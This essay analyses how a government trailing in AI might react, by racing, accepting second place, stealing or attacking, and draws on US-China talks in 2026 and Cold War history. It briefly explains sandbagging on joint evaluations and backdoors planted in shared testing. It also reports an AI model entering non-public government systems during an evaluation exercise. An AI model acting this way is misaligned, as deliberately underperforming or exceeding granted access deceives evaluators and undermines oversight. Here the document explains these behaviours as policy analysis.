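# How a state responds when it is shown to be behind in AI

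## What it means for a state to be shown that it is behind in AI

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) know only part of what their rivals can do, and one may learn that it is clearly behind. The simplest case is a shared test. Suppose two rival governments agree on 200 computer security problems, each of which would take a skilled engineer a day. Each government runs its country's best AI model on all of them while officials from the other side watch. One model solves 160 problems and the other solves 70. The leaders of the second country, whose own companies may have told them the race was close, now have to decide what to do.

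During the twentieth century, governments were shown to be behind their rivals in battleships, atomic bombs and computers. In AI, the two main competitors are the United States and China, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes China as slightly behind at the cutting edge. The country with the weaker systems is the trailing state, and its rival is the leading state. Analysts usually express the capability gap between them as the number of months the trailing state would need to reach the leader's current level.

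Confirmed inferiority means that the trailing state's own leaders believe it is behind, based on evidence they trust. A president who reads gloomy briefings but wonders whether the national laboratories are exaggerating only suspects that the country is behind. A rival's claim is even weaker evidence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that on 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China, which is trying to build its own AI chips, was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending export controls that his government had tightened that same week. A Chinese official would learn more from the remark about American policy than about Chinese chips, which engineers at home could explain better.

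Once a state has confirmation that it is behind in AI, it can no longer wait for better evidence. Theorists who model AI races disagree on whether this knowledge calms the trailing state or provokes it.

### How leaders come to believe it

Most of what people know about the gap comes from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that anyone can put to a released model. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, combines benchmark scores into a ranking. In July 2026 it ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, third in the world. By mid-September the model had fallen to ninth, behind new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

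A minister who dislikes such a ranking can find grounds to reject it. Public rankings don't cover models that companies have trained but not released. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Because of unreleased models like this one, the trailing state may be further behind than the ranking suggests. Its own laboratories may also have something better than they have published, which optimists in the government will prefer to believe. A laboratory can also raise its model's score by training it on the test questions, or on close copies, without making it much better at real work.

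The choice of benchmark questions matters too. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a think tank under China's industry ministry, says that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks. A benchmark written in English would not measure that advantage.

In a shared evaluation both governments see the results, which removes some of these doubts and adds others. Either side could have held back on the 200 problems by entering an older model or by instructing its best one to fail the most sensitive tasks. Researchers call this sandbagging. Because a model may have failed some problems on purpose, its score shows only the minimum it can do. That is bad news for the trailing state, since the leader may be able to solve more than 160. The trailing state's officials know whether their own 70 was honest. They can still suspect the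 leader of raising its score through leaked questions or hidden help from human experts, though close observation of the test makes that difficult. They can also complain about who wrote the questions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that states and companies tend to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests, and a joint test would offer the same temptation.

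A more convincing joint test requires each side to show the other more. Bucknall and colleagues describe four dangers in technical safety work between rivals. It may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets from fields other than AI, or give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software. Testing is particularly likely to reveal secrets from other fields. Questions about whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon involve sensitive national security information, and estimating what AI-driven attacks could do to a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks. They consider evaluations and shared infrastructure harder for rivals to cooperate on than common protocols or research on verification.

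Verification here means checking a claim that somebody has already made, for example that a company used a stated amount of computing power to train a model, whereas an evaluation looks for things nobody has yet stated. One model for limited checking is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI equivalent might let the leading state announce a score and the trailing state check that the score is accurate, with no access to the model. This would confirm the gap while revealing fewer secrets than access to the model would. Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of check a verifiable audit and list it as a candidate for cooperation, though they describe several of the supporting methods as immature. They also warn that a partner could build a flaw into the checking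 procedure and use it later to fake compliance.

Intelligence services can learn what public rankings miss, such as unreleased models and internal test scores. But the leaders who receive their reports can seldom check them. A source may be a plant, and secrecy keeps the reports from most of the engineers who could judge whether they are plausible. Official talks can provide some similar information openly. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials argue that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Presumably Beijing can learn about Washington in the same way.

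Leaders may also see the rival's systems at work. Lim and Kok recount how, in July 2026, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI could make software flaws easier to find and turn into weapons. Such an event is harder to dismiss than a table of scores. It still leaves room for doubt, because outsiders cannot easily tell how much people helped or how many attempts failed first, and a government that wants to impress a rival will choose the task its systems do best.

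### Four responses

Predictions of what a government does once it believes the evidence fall into four groups.

A state that is shown to be behind in AI may race harder through crash acceleration, a sudden, state-led increase in money, people and risk-taking meant to close the gap quickly. For example, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet atomic bomb.

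A state shown to be behind in AI may accept second place. It can settle for a fixed ratio to the leader's strength, compete on something else, or cut spending. Japan settled for a ratio in 1922, when it agreed to keep three tons of capital ships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept. A trailing state can go further and join the stronger side in return for protection or a share of the gains, which political scientists call bandwagoning. After cancelling its own long-range missile, Britain agreed in 1962 to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines.

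A state shown to be behind in AI may steal what it lacks, by spying on laboratories or by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, with or without the owner's permission. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of this kind, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless".

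A state that is shown to be behind may also threaten the leader's AI projects, and perhaps attack them. Preventive action is force or sabotage that a state uses now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Japan attacked the American fleet in December 1941, while American shipyards were building a navy that Japan could not hope to match.

### How large the gap is now

A China Daily article on 9 October 2026 included two measures of the gap that look very different. Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, estimated the gap at two to three months, or roughly one generation of models. Before DeepSeek's breakthrough, he said, it was two to three years.

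Part of the difference comes from the units. An estimate in months is usually made by taking the trailing side's best score today and finding when the leading side first reached it. If the winner of the 200-problem test already had a model nine months ago that could solve 70, the gap is nine months. A percentage compares the two sides' scores today, and the number of months it corresponds to depends on how fast scores are rising. Near the top of a test, a small percentage gap can mean a large difference in failure rates. Models that score 95 and 98 out of 100 differ by about 3 percent, but the weaker one fails two and a half times as often.

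Even a gap measured in months does not predict how long catching up will take. A state nine months behind will reach the leader's current level in nine months only if it improves as fast as the leader did, and by then the leader will have advanced further.

Any such figure also depends on which models and skills it covers. Artificial Analysis scored some models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot above DeepSeek's on its own composite tests, so the figure changes with the model chosen to represent China. A composite combines many abilities into one number, and a country can be close in general ability while lagging in the skill its security ministry cares about most, such as finding software flaws.

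Timing accounts for some of the rest. Bloomberg's 3 percent figure came after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September, and one strong release on either side can move such a figure within weeks. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that month that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

A gap measured in months is more informative to a government than one measured as a percentage, though Zhang's estimate is the judgement of one expert on the trailing side. Neither figure can account for much of what laboratories keep private. Bessent's "many years" is compatible with both because he was talking about chips. An official who thinks computing power will decide the race may well see the chip gap as the real one. How much any of these gaps matters to Beijing depends on what Chinese leaders want from AI, which is disputed.

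### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held only one official dialogue on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. More than two years passed before the next one, a gap that Xiao (2026) calls remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In May 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume talks, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

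Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and they nearly match. The American text uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence" or SI, and sets the next exchange for "by November", while the Chinese text says "in November". Neither government explained which incidents would warrant a report or how the other side should respond to one, and EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel.

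The channel is for emergencies, but it could also reveal evidence about the gap. To warn a rival that a model is out of control, a government has to describe roughly what the model did, which reveals some of what it can do. A leading state might hesitate to send the warning for that reason. The record of earlier hotlines is also discouraging. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, is more hopeful, arguing that an alert system requires only that both sides admit to shared vulnerabilities and can come before strategic trust.

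Bessent's plan comes closest to a shared evaluation. On 10 November he said in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list this item. Because the plan is to exchange methods, the two governments could discuss test design for years without either learning how the other's best model scores, although they would need common methods before the scores could be comparable. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' endorsement will produce a channel with no process behind it.

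Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than the promise Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which was about nuclear weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry said Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

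Neither government appears to have reported a separate November session of the dialogue, so the summit may have taken its place. If so, the round produced a principle about military decisions but no change since September on model testing or the threshold for an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

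## The view that a trailing state will race harder

A government that trails in AI has to guess what its rival will do with the lead. The rival's present leaders may mean no harm, but they can't guarantee how their successors will act, or even how they themselves will act once they are stronger. A trailing government that thinks this way will want strong AI of its own, whatever the leading state says about its intentions.

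Stalin thought this way about the atomic bomb. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) summarises the historian David Holloway's finding that Stalin saw the danger in the American monopoly rather than in the bomb itself. Holloway argues that even if President Truman had given up all thought of nuclear threats, Stalin would still have counted the American bombs in the balance of power.

A visible lead also changes budget arguments inside the trailing state. A finance minister may suspect the laboratories of exaggerating the rival's progress to get more money. She can no longer argue this once she has seen the rival's lead in a joint test, though she may still think the money would do more good elsewhere.

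The rival's success also removes some of the risk of trying. Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, suspected for years that Western intelligence was feeding him false reports about atomic research to make the Soviet Union waste a fortune on work with no future. He could not think so after Hiroshima. A laboratory planning a very expensive AI training run has a similar worry, that the new model will be little better than the last one, but if a rival's model already has the ability the laboratory wants, some method must produce it.

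People have long disagreed about how much this knowledge helps. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) recounts that in the late 1940s many American scientists thought the bomb's only real secret was that it would work, and that Hiroshima had given this away. Better-informed generals such as Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project, thought a newcomer would still have to rediscover many practical techniques, and that secrecy would slow it down. The Soviet programme gives some support to both views.

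### The Soviet bomb

Soviet leaders had good information about the Western bomb project for almost four years before they began to race. In October 1941 a spy in London passed them a British report that a uranium bomb was feasible within two or three years. They did nothing with it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Beria thought the material from his British agents was suspiciously good. Holloway stresses in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018) that Soviet physicists could have used the report. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had already calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium.

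Stalin restarted the research in September 1942. His order, the Soviet State Defense Committee's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), required the Academy of Sciences to set up a laboratory and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb or a uranium fuel was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge, though he had doubts about whether the work was worth doing in wartime. Holloway estimates that the project employed perhaps 1,000 people by early 1945, and possibly fewer. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for another 400 people for the main laboratory.

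At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet officials who were there later wrote that Stalin wanted to speed up the Soviet project. Even so, Holloway thinks Hiroshima came as a shock. Soviet agents had predicted an explosion equal to about 5 kilotons of TNT, and the bomb was far more destructive.

Stalin signed the decree creating the Special Committee on 20 August 1945. Beria chaired it, and two of its nine members were scientists. The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) also created the First Main Directorate to run the laboratories and factories, under the man who had been running the munitions industry. The committee had its own account at the State Bank, and no other organisation could interfere with the directorate's work or ask about it without special permission. Stalin also told Beria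 to organise foreign intelligence on atomic bombs and the uranium industry, so the crash programme included spying from its first day.

According to Kurchatov's notes of their meeting on 25 January 1946, Stalin promised him every kind of help and told him to work "on a Russian scale", without worrying about cost. The Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the Soviet atomic project, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction, and about 100,000 in the weapons laboratory and the plants. In a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls adds that prisoners did much of the mining and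 building, and that the state freed very few of them, even after their sentences had ended.

Uranium was the hardest thing to get. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would find enough, and Groves claimed that December that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found very large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. The experimental reactor started that December, four years after the first American one, and a plutonium-producing reactor followed in June 1948. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date, and trouble with the plutonium reactor added to the delay.

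The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, with the force of about 20 kilotons of TNT. It used the same design as the American plutonium bomb of 1945. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) had set that design as the goal. Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to be quick. They got the design from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory.

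Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated in 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without spies, which implies a saving of roughly one and a half to three years. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the time saved, because Soviet scientists did not trust the stolen material and redid the work themselves. The spies also helped less with producing the uranium or plutonium, which takes most of the labour in making a bomb. His doubt seems to me only partly right, because Dean in 1950 and a historian with Soviet documents separately arrived at overlapping ranges.

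The Soviet case strongly supports the prediction in one respect. Stalin did little during almost four years of secret reports about the American bomb, but two weeks after Hiroshima put its existence beyond doubt, he began one of the largest projects in the country to build his own. The case is a poor guide to AI in other ways. Hiroshima showed him what the bomb did to a city as well as who had it, whereas a joint test shows only who is ahead. And although a copy of a four-year-old American bomb was still a terrible weapon in 1949, a copy of a four-year-old AI model might be worth very little.

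### The American response to Sputnik

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on 4 October 1957. A month later it launched a much heavier one with a dog on board. In December the United States tried to launch its own satellite on a Vanguard rocket, which rose about a metre, fell back and exploded on live television.

President Eisenhower wanted a modest response. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had left him less worried about Soviet rockets than the public was, and he resisted much of the new military spending that his advisers and critics proposed, including those who warned of a "missile gap". Even so, within a year the government had several new institutions. Eisenhower appointed James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his full-time science adviser in November 1957. The Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency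 in February 1958, and NASA opened that October with a first-year budget of about $330 million.

Congress also raised the National Science Foundation's budget to about $134 million for 1959, roughly three times the previous year's. In September 1958 it passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided close to $1 billion over four years for student loans and for the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Members had voted down general federal aid to schools more than once in the 1950s, but this time supporters described education spending as a matter of defence.

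The largest sums came only after a second defeat, Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth in April 1961. Six weeks later, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a Moon landing before the end of the decade. NASA's budget rose from a little under $1 billion for 1961 to about $5 billion for 1964.

Sputnik made it easier to win arguments about cost. R. David Edelman, who advised President Obama on technology, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that the United States does very well economically and politically when it has a competitor, and that it did so in the Soviet era. He also thinks American officials mostly use talk of an AI race to justify policies they have already chosen. Some post-Sputnik spending fits that description, since its supporters had wanted it for years.

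When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States was behind in only one respect. Its economy was much larger than the Soviet one, and the army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun could probably have launched a satellite in 1956 if Washington had allowed it. Once the team had permission, it put Explorer 1 into orbit in 84 days. The American response to Sputnik is therefore a better guide to what Washington would do if China took the lead in AI than to what a poorer state would do if it were behind.

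### China since the chip controls

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's office in China, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that China had its own Sputnik moment when the program AlphaGo beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months later, China's State Council published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030 and a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Officials had begun drafting the plan before the match, so the defeat can't fully explain it.

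In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of much of the equipment for making them. Some experts then thought American technology was at least three years ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). China's main chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third phase in May 2024. In January 2025 the state set up a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan, and in March it announced a venture capital fund meant to draw about 1 trillion yuan into new technologies over 20 years. That October the Communist Party's leaders called for "extraordinary measures" in chips and other core technologies in the five-year plan that began in 2026.

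Chinese firms have found ways around the bans. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would release new AI chips each year through 2028. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, doubts that a single Huawei chip will ever match one from Nvidia, the American market leader. But Huawei can link many weaker chips together, using what it learned from building 5G networks. Chinese chipmakers also use older machines to print fine patterns in several passes, because the only company that makes the newest machines is Dutch and can't sell them to China. Chan thinks the results may be good enough for running AI models, even if training the largest ones remains difficult.

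The Chinese government has also limited purchases of the American chips that were still legal. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips. In January 2026, Washington allowed sales of a stronger Nvidia chip, the H200. Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers at first turned it away, but that the government approved some purchases later that month.

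China's refusals to buy Nvidia chips make more sense as an effort to end its dependence on a rival, even if that slows its progress now, because a government that cared only about having the best model next year would buy every Nvidia chip it could get. Chan says China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders take AI very seriously but mainly want to spread it through factories, hospitals and government offices, while American companies pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. So China is racing more clearly in chips than in frontier models.

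Part of the chip effort began long before 2022. The first phase of the chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and the second raised about 204 billion in 2019. State money was therefore rising before the controls: the second phase was 1.5 times the size of the first, and the third was 1.7 times the size of the second. A 2015 industrial plan also called for China to make 70 percent of its core components and materials by 2025. American restrictions began before October 2022 too, with measures against the telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019.

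The bigger change after 2022 was among the companies that buy chips. They had little reason to use weaker domestic products while Nvidia would sell to them, and the controls gave them a reason. Edelman doubts that anyone will ever know whether President Xi Jinping, who would have called for domestic chips in any case, would have had the support at home for such an expensive effort without American pressure. Judging by the dates, I think the plans came first and the controls added urgency and customers.

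### States that cannot afford to race

A crash programme needs people, money and materials that the state can take from other uses. In October 1941 the Soviet Union had the British report on the atomic bomb, but it was losing a war and did not act on the report. In August 1945 the country was ruined but at peace, and it could move hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them prisoners, into mines and building sites. It had little wealth to spare, but Stalin had the power to command labour.

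Other states have lacked both. After Brazil began building dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time, in 1907, Argentina ordered two of its own. Chile, the third naval power in the region, was still paying for the earthquake of 1906 and had lost much of its income from nitrate exports, so it did not order one until 1911. Brazil also ran short of money and sold its third dreadnought to the Ottoman Empire before it was finished. Some formal models of races similarly predict that a state far enough behind gives up.

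Most governments cannot afford to develop frontier AI. Chan cites estimates that American companies will spend $1 trillion or more on data centres and computing equipment in 2027. Edelman suspects that a few American technology companies generate more spare cash than the Chinese state can direct to AI.

For China the scarce item, advanced chips, is also physical. Groves tried to corner the world's uranium, much as American officials now restrict chips, but he failed because uranium turned out to be common. Advanced chips require factories that have to be built. Chan says no single country has ever reproduced the whole chip supply chain at home, as China is trying to do, and he doubts that China will fully catch up because the leaders keep advancing. A leading state that controls such an input can make the race much longer, even if it may not stop its rival from racing.

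### Whether racing provokes racing

A leading state may decide to race because it expects the trailing state to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), where racing means developing frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then change two of them. The table shows one state's payoff before and after the changes. Only the order of the numbers matters.

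| | The state does not race | The state races |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival does not race | 3, unchanged | 4, lowered to 3 |
| Its rival races | 0, unchanged | 2, lowered to 1 |

The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The revised payoff is lower when both states race, because hurried development raises the risk of catastrophes such as losing control of AI systems or nuclear war. The revised payoff for racing alone is also lower, because a small lead may not give a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival can resist the leader's will.

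With the new numbers in the table, racing and restraint do equally well against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against a rival that races. The new numbers alone therefore cannot justify restraint. The case for it depends mostly on a further claim, that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Their reasons are that a state that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary, and that a state that does not race can still use deterrence or offer cooperation. They do not say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no state is in that position.

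The American hydrogen bomb is good evidence for this view. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) describes how its supporters argued in 1949 that the Soviet Union, having tested an atomic bomb earlier than expected, might also be ahead on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In fact Soviet physicists had recommended a full programme that summer, but Beria had not acted. Truman announced the American programme on 31 January 1950. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within about a month. In his covering letter Beria wrote that the Soviet Union needed the weapon because the enemy would have it.

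The reply is that the Soviet Union would have gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb anyway. Two groups of its physicists had been studying hydrogen bombs since 1948, and Beria may have just been waiting for the atomic test. Andrei Sakharov, who designed the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness, and pressed on either way. The earlier atomic race supports this. Stalin learned from Fuchs's reports how few bombs the Americans had, nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, and he did not slow down. When Washington proposed international control of atomic energy, he suspected a plan to make the American monopoly permanent.

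I find the reply persuasive for a state that is clearly behind and believes the technology is decisive. Such a state fears the leader's advantage, and restraint by the leader does not remove it. The reply is less persuasive about timing and scale, which Truman's announcement did affect, and it is of limited use for judging China, whose leaders may not see AI as Stalin saw the bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers between countries.

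A trailing state that races can also provoke the leader. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 frightened the United States when the Soviet Union had hardly any usable bombs, and the American superbomb programme followed within months. In November 1952 the United States tested a device with a yield of about 10 megatons. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested nine months later, yielded about 0.4 megatons.

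## The view that it will accept second place or side with the leader

Trager (2024) points out in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a state may cede the prize to its rival if it learns it is far behind. It can do so in three ways that are easy to confuse.

A state that bandwagons relies on the stronger side for weapons, technology or protection. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s, gave it up under American pressure and kept its American alliance. A state that settles for an unequal ratio of arms remains a rival, but both sides agree to limit what they build. A state can also drop out of one contest to compete in another. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet navy built submarines and missiles that could sink American aircraft carriers instead of trying to match the carriers. China's emphasis on spreading AI through its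 economy, rather than reaching AGI first, may be a similar choice.

These outcomes have very different consequences for the leading state. A state that sides with the leader adds to the leader's strength for as long as it stays loyal, but a state that has agreed to a ratio can abandon it and start building again. A state that moves to another contest may be more dangerous there.

### When states join the stronger side

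The political scientist Stephen Walt argues that a threatened state will usually balance, or ally with others against the source of the threat. His main reason, given in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), is that a state that joins the dominant power has to trust it to stay benevolent, so it is safer among allies who could not easily dominate it. After surveying alliances in the Middle East, he concluded in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning, or siding with the threatening state.

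In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), Walt measures the threat a state poses by its power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union about 13.5 percent, yet Western Europe allied with the United States because the Soviet army was closer and the Soviet government seemed more hostile. Similarly, if Japan decided to rely on American AI, it could be balancing against China, even though it would be joining the state with the stronger AI.

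Walt expects balancing mainly from strong states that have credible allies and choose sides before the outcome of a war is clear. Weak and isolated states are more likely to bandwagon, as are states that choose sides once one army is clearly winning. A government convinced that its rival's lead in AI had already settled the contest might reason like a state late in a war and side with the leader.

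Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, replies that Walt undercounted bandwagoning by studying only states that faced a serious threat. Many states join the stronger side to gain something. Italy declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany was about to win, mainly to share the spoils, and Stalin was eager to fight Japan in 1945 for a similar reason. Schweller concludes that states balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get what they want, so a leader can attract followers with rewards, without threatening them.

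Walt's theory covers how threatened states behave, and Schweller's also covers states that nobody is threatening, so the two conflict less than they seem to. For AI, Schweller's theory matters most for countries that were never in the race, since the leader can offer them chips, data centres and access to its models. Walt's is more relevant to a trailing great power, which would put itself at the mercy of the one state able to dominate it if it sided with the leader.

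Michael Horowitz writes in *The diffusion of military power* that when a new way of fighting appears, a state can adopt it, counter it, form an alliance or move towards neutrality. His adoption-capacity theory explains the choice by how much money the innovation requires and how far an armed force must reorganise itself to use it.

Aircraft carriers are expensive and hard to operate well. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Horowitz's 2010 book, reports his finding that most countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles to carriers. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require less reorganisation. Many states that could have built them relied on the United States instead and accepted alliance obligations in return. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli criticised Horowitz's research design in an H-Diplo/ISSF debate, but their criticism concerned suicide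 terrorism, not carriers or nuclear weapons.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz described two futures for AI. If civilian companies lead and military uses resemble civilian ones, AI will spread quickly and early leads will not last. If only the richest countries and companies can afford the computing power needed, the leaders may pull further ahead. Both have partly happened. A state that cannot afford to train a frontier model can still download a fairly recent one from a Chinese company, so it can stop competing for the lead and still use AI.

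### Japan and the naval ratio

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were in a battleship race that strained all three budgets. At the Washington Conference in November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building capital ships for ten years, scrap those under construction, and keep the American, British and Japanese fleets in a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6.

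Japan's navy wanted a ratio of 10 to 7 with the American fleet. According to Tadashi Nakatani in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, it had calculated that it would need at least 70 percent of its opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. Naval planners assumed that a fleet attacking across an ocean had to be about 50 percent larger than the defender's. At 10 to 7 the American fleet would be 43 percent larger than the Japanese one, which is too little by that rule, and at 10 to 6 it would be 67 percent larger, which is enough.

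Hughes knew how far Japan would retreat because Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau in New York was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. According to the U.S. Army, the bureau worked through nearly 5,000 messages from the participating countries in a few months. On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates to fall back from 7 to 6.5 and, if necessary, to 6, provided the United States did not strengthen its Pacific bases. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) credits the decrypts with helping American negotiators push Japan to its minimum, though it calls them "of mixed importance" because some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already reported.

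The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, had good reasons to accept even a ratio of 6 to America's 10. The navy was taking roughly a third of the national budget, and the United States could outbuild Japan if the race went on. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes that he saw a treaty would also shrink the American fleet. In a message he dictated for the navy ministry, he added that Japan could not fight the United States because only the United States could lend it the money for a large war.

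Japan accepted second place worldwide in the treaty of February 1922, which allowed it 315,000 tons of capital ships and the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, according to EBSCO. The treaty also barred all three from adding fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its lower limit.

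The limits lasted almost fifteen years. They did not cover cruisers, so the powers raced to build them until a 1930 conference in London limited those too. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the London terms over the objections of the naval general staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, and officers who had opposed Kato's settlement took over the navy's senior posts. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and in 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

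Growth in American strength does not explain this, since the United States had not even built up to its limits. The change came from inside Japan, where people who had thought 60 percent tolerable lost power to people who never had. A ratio for AI would face the same danger and be harder to check. Battleships took years to build and anyone could count them. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the number of advanced chips in a country's data centres.

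### Britain's reliance on American weapons

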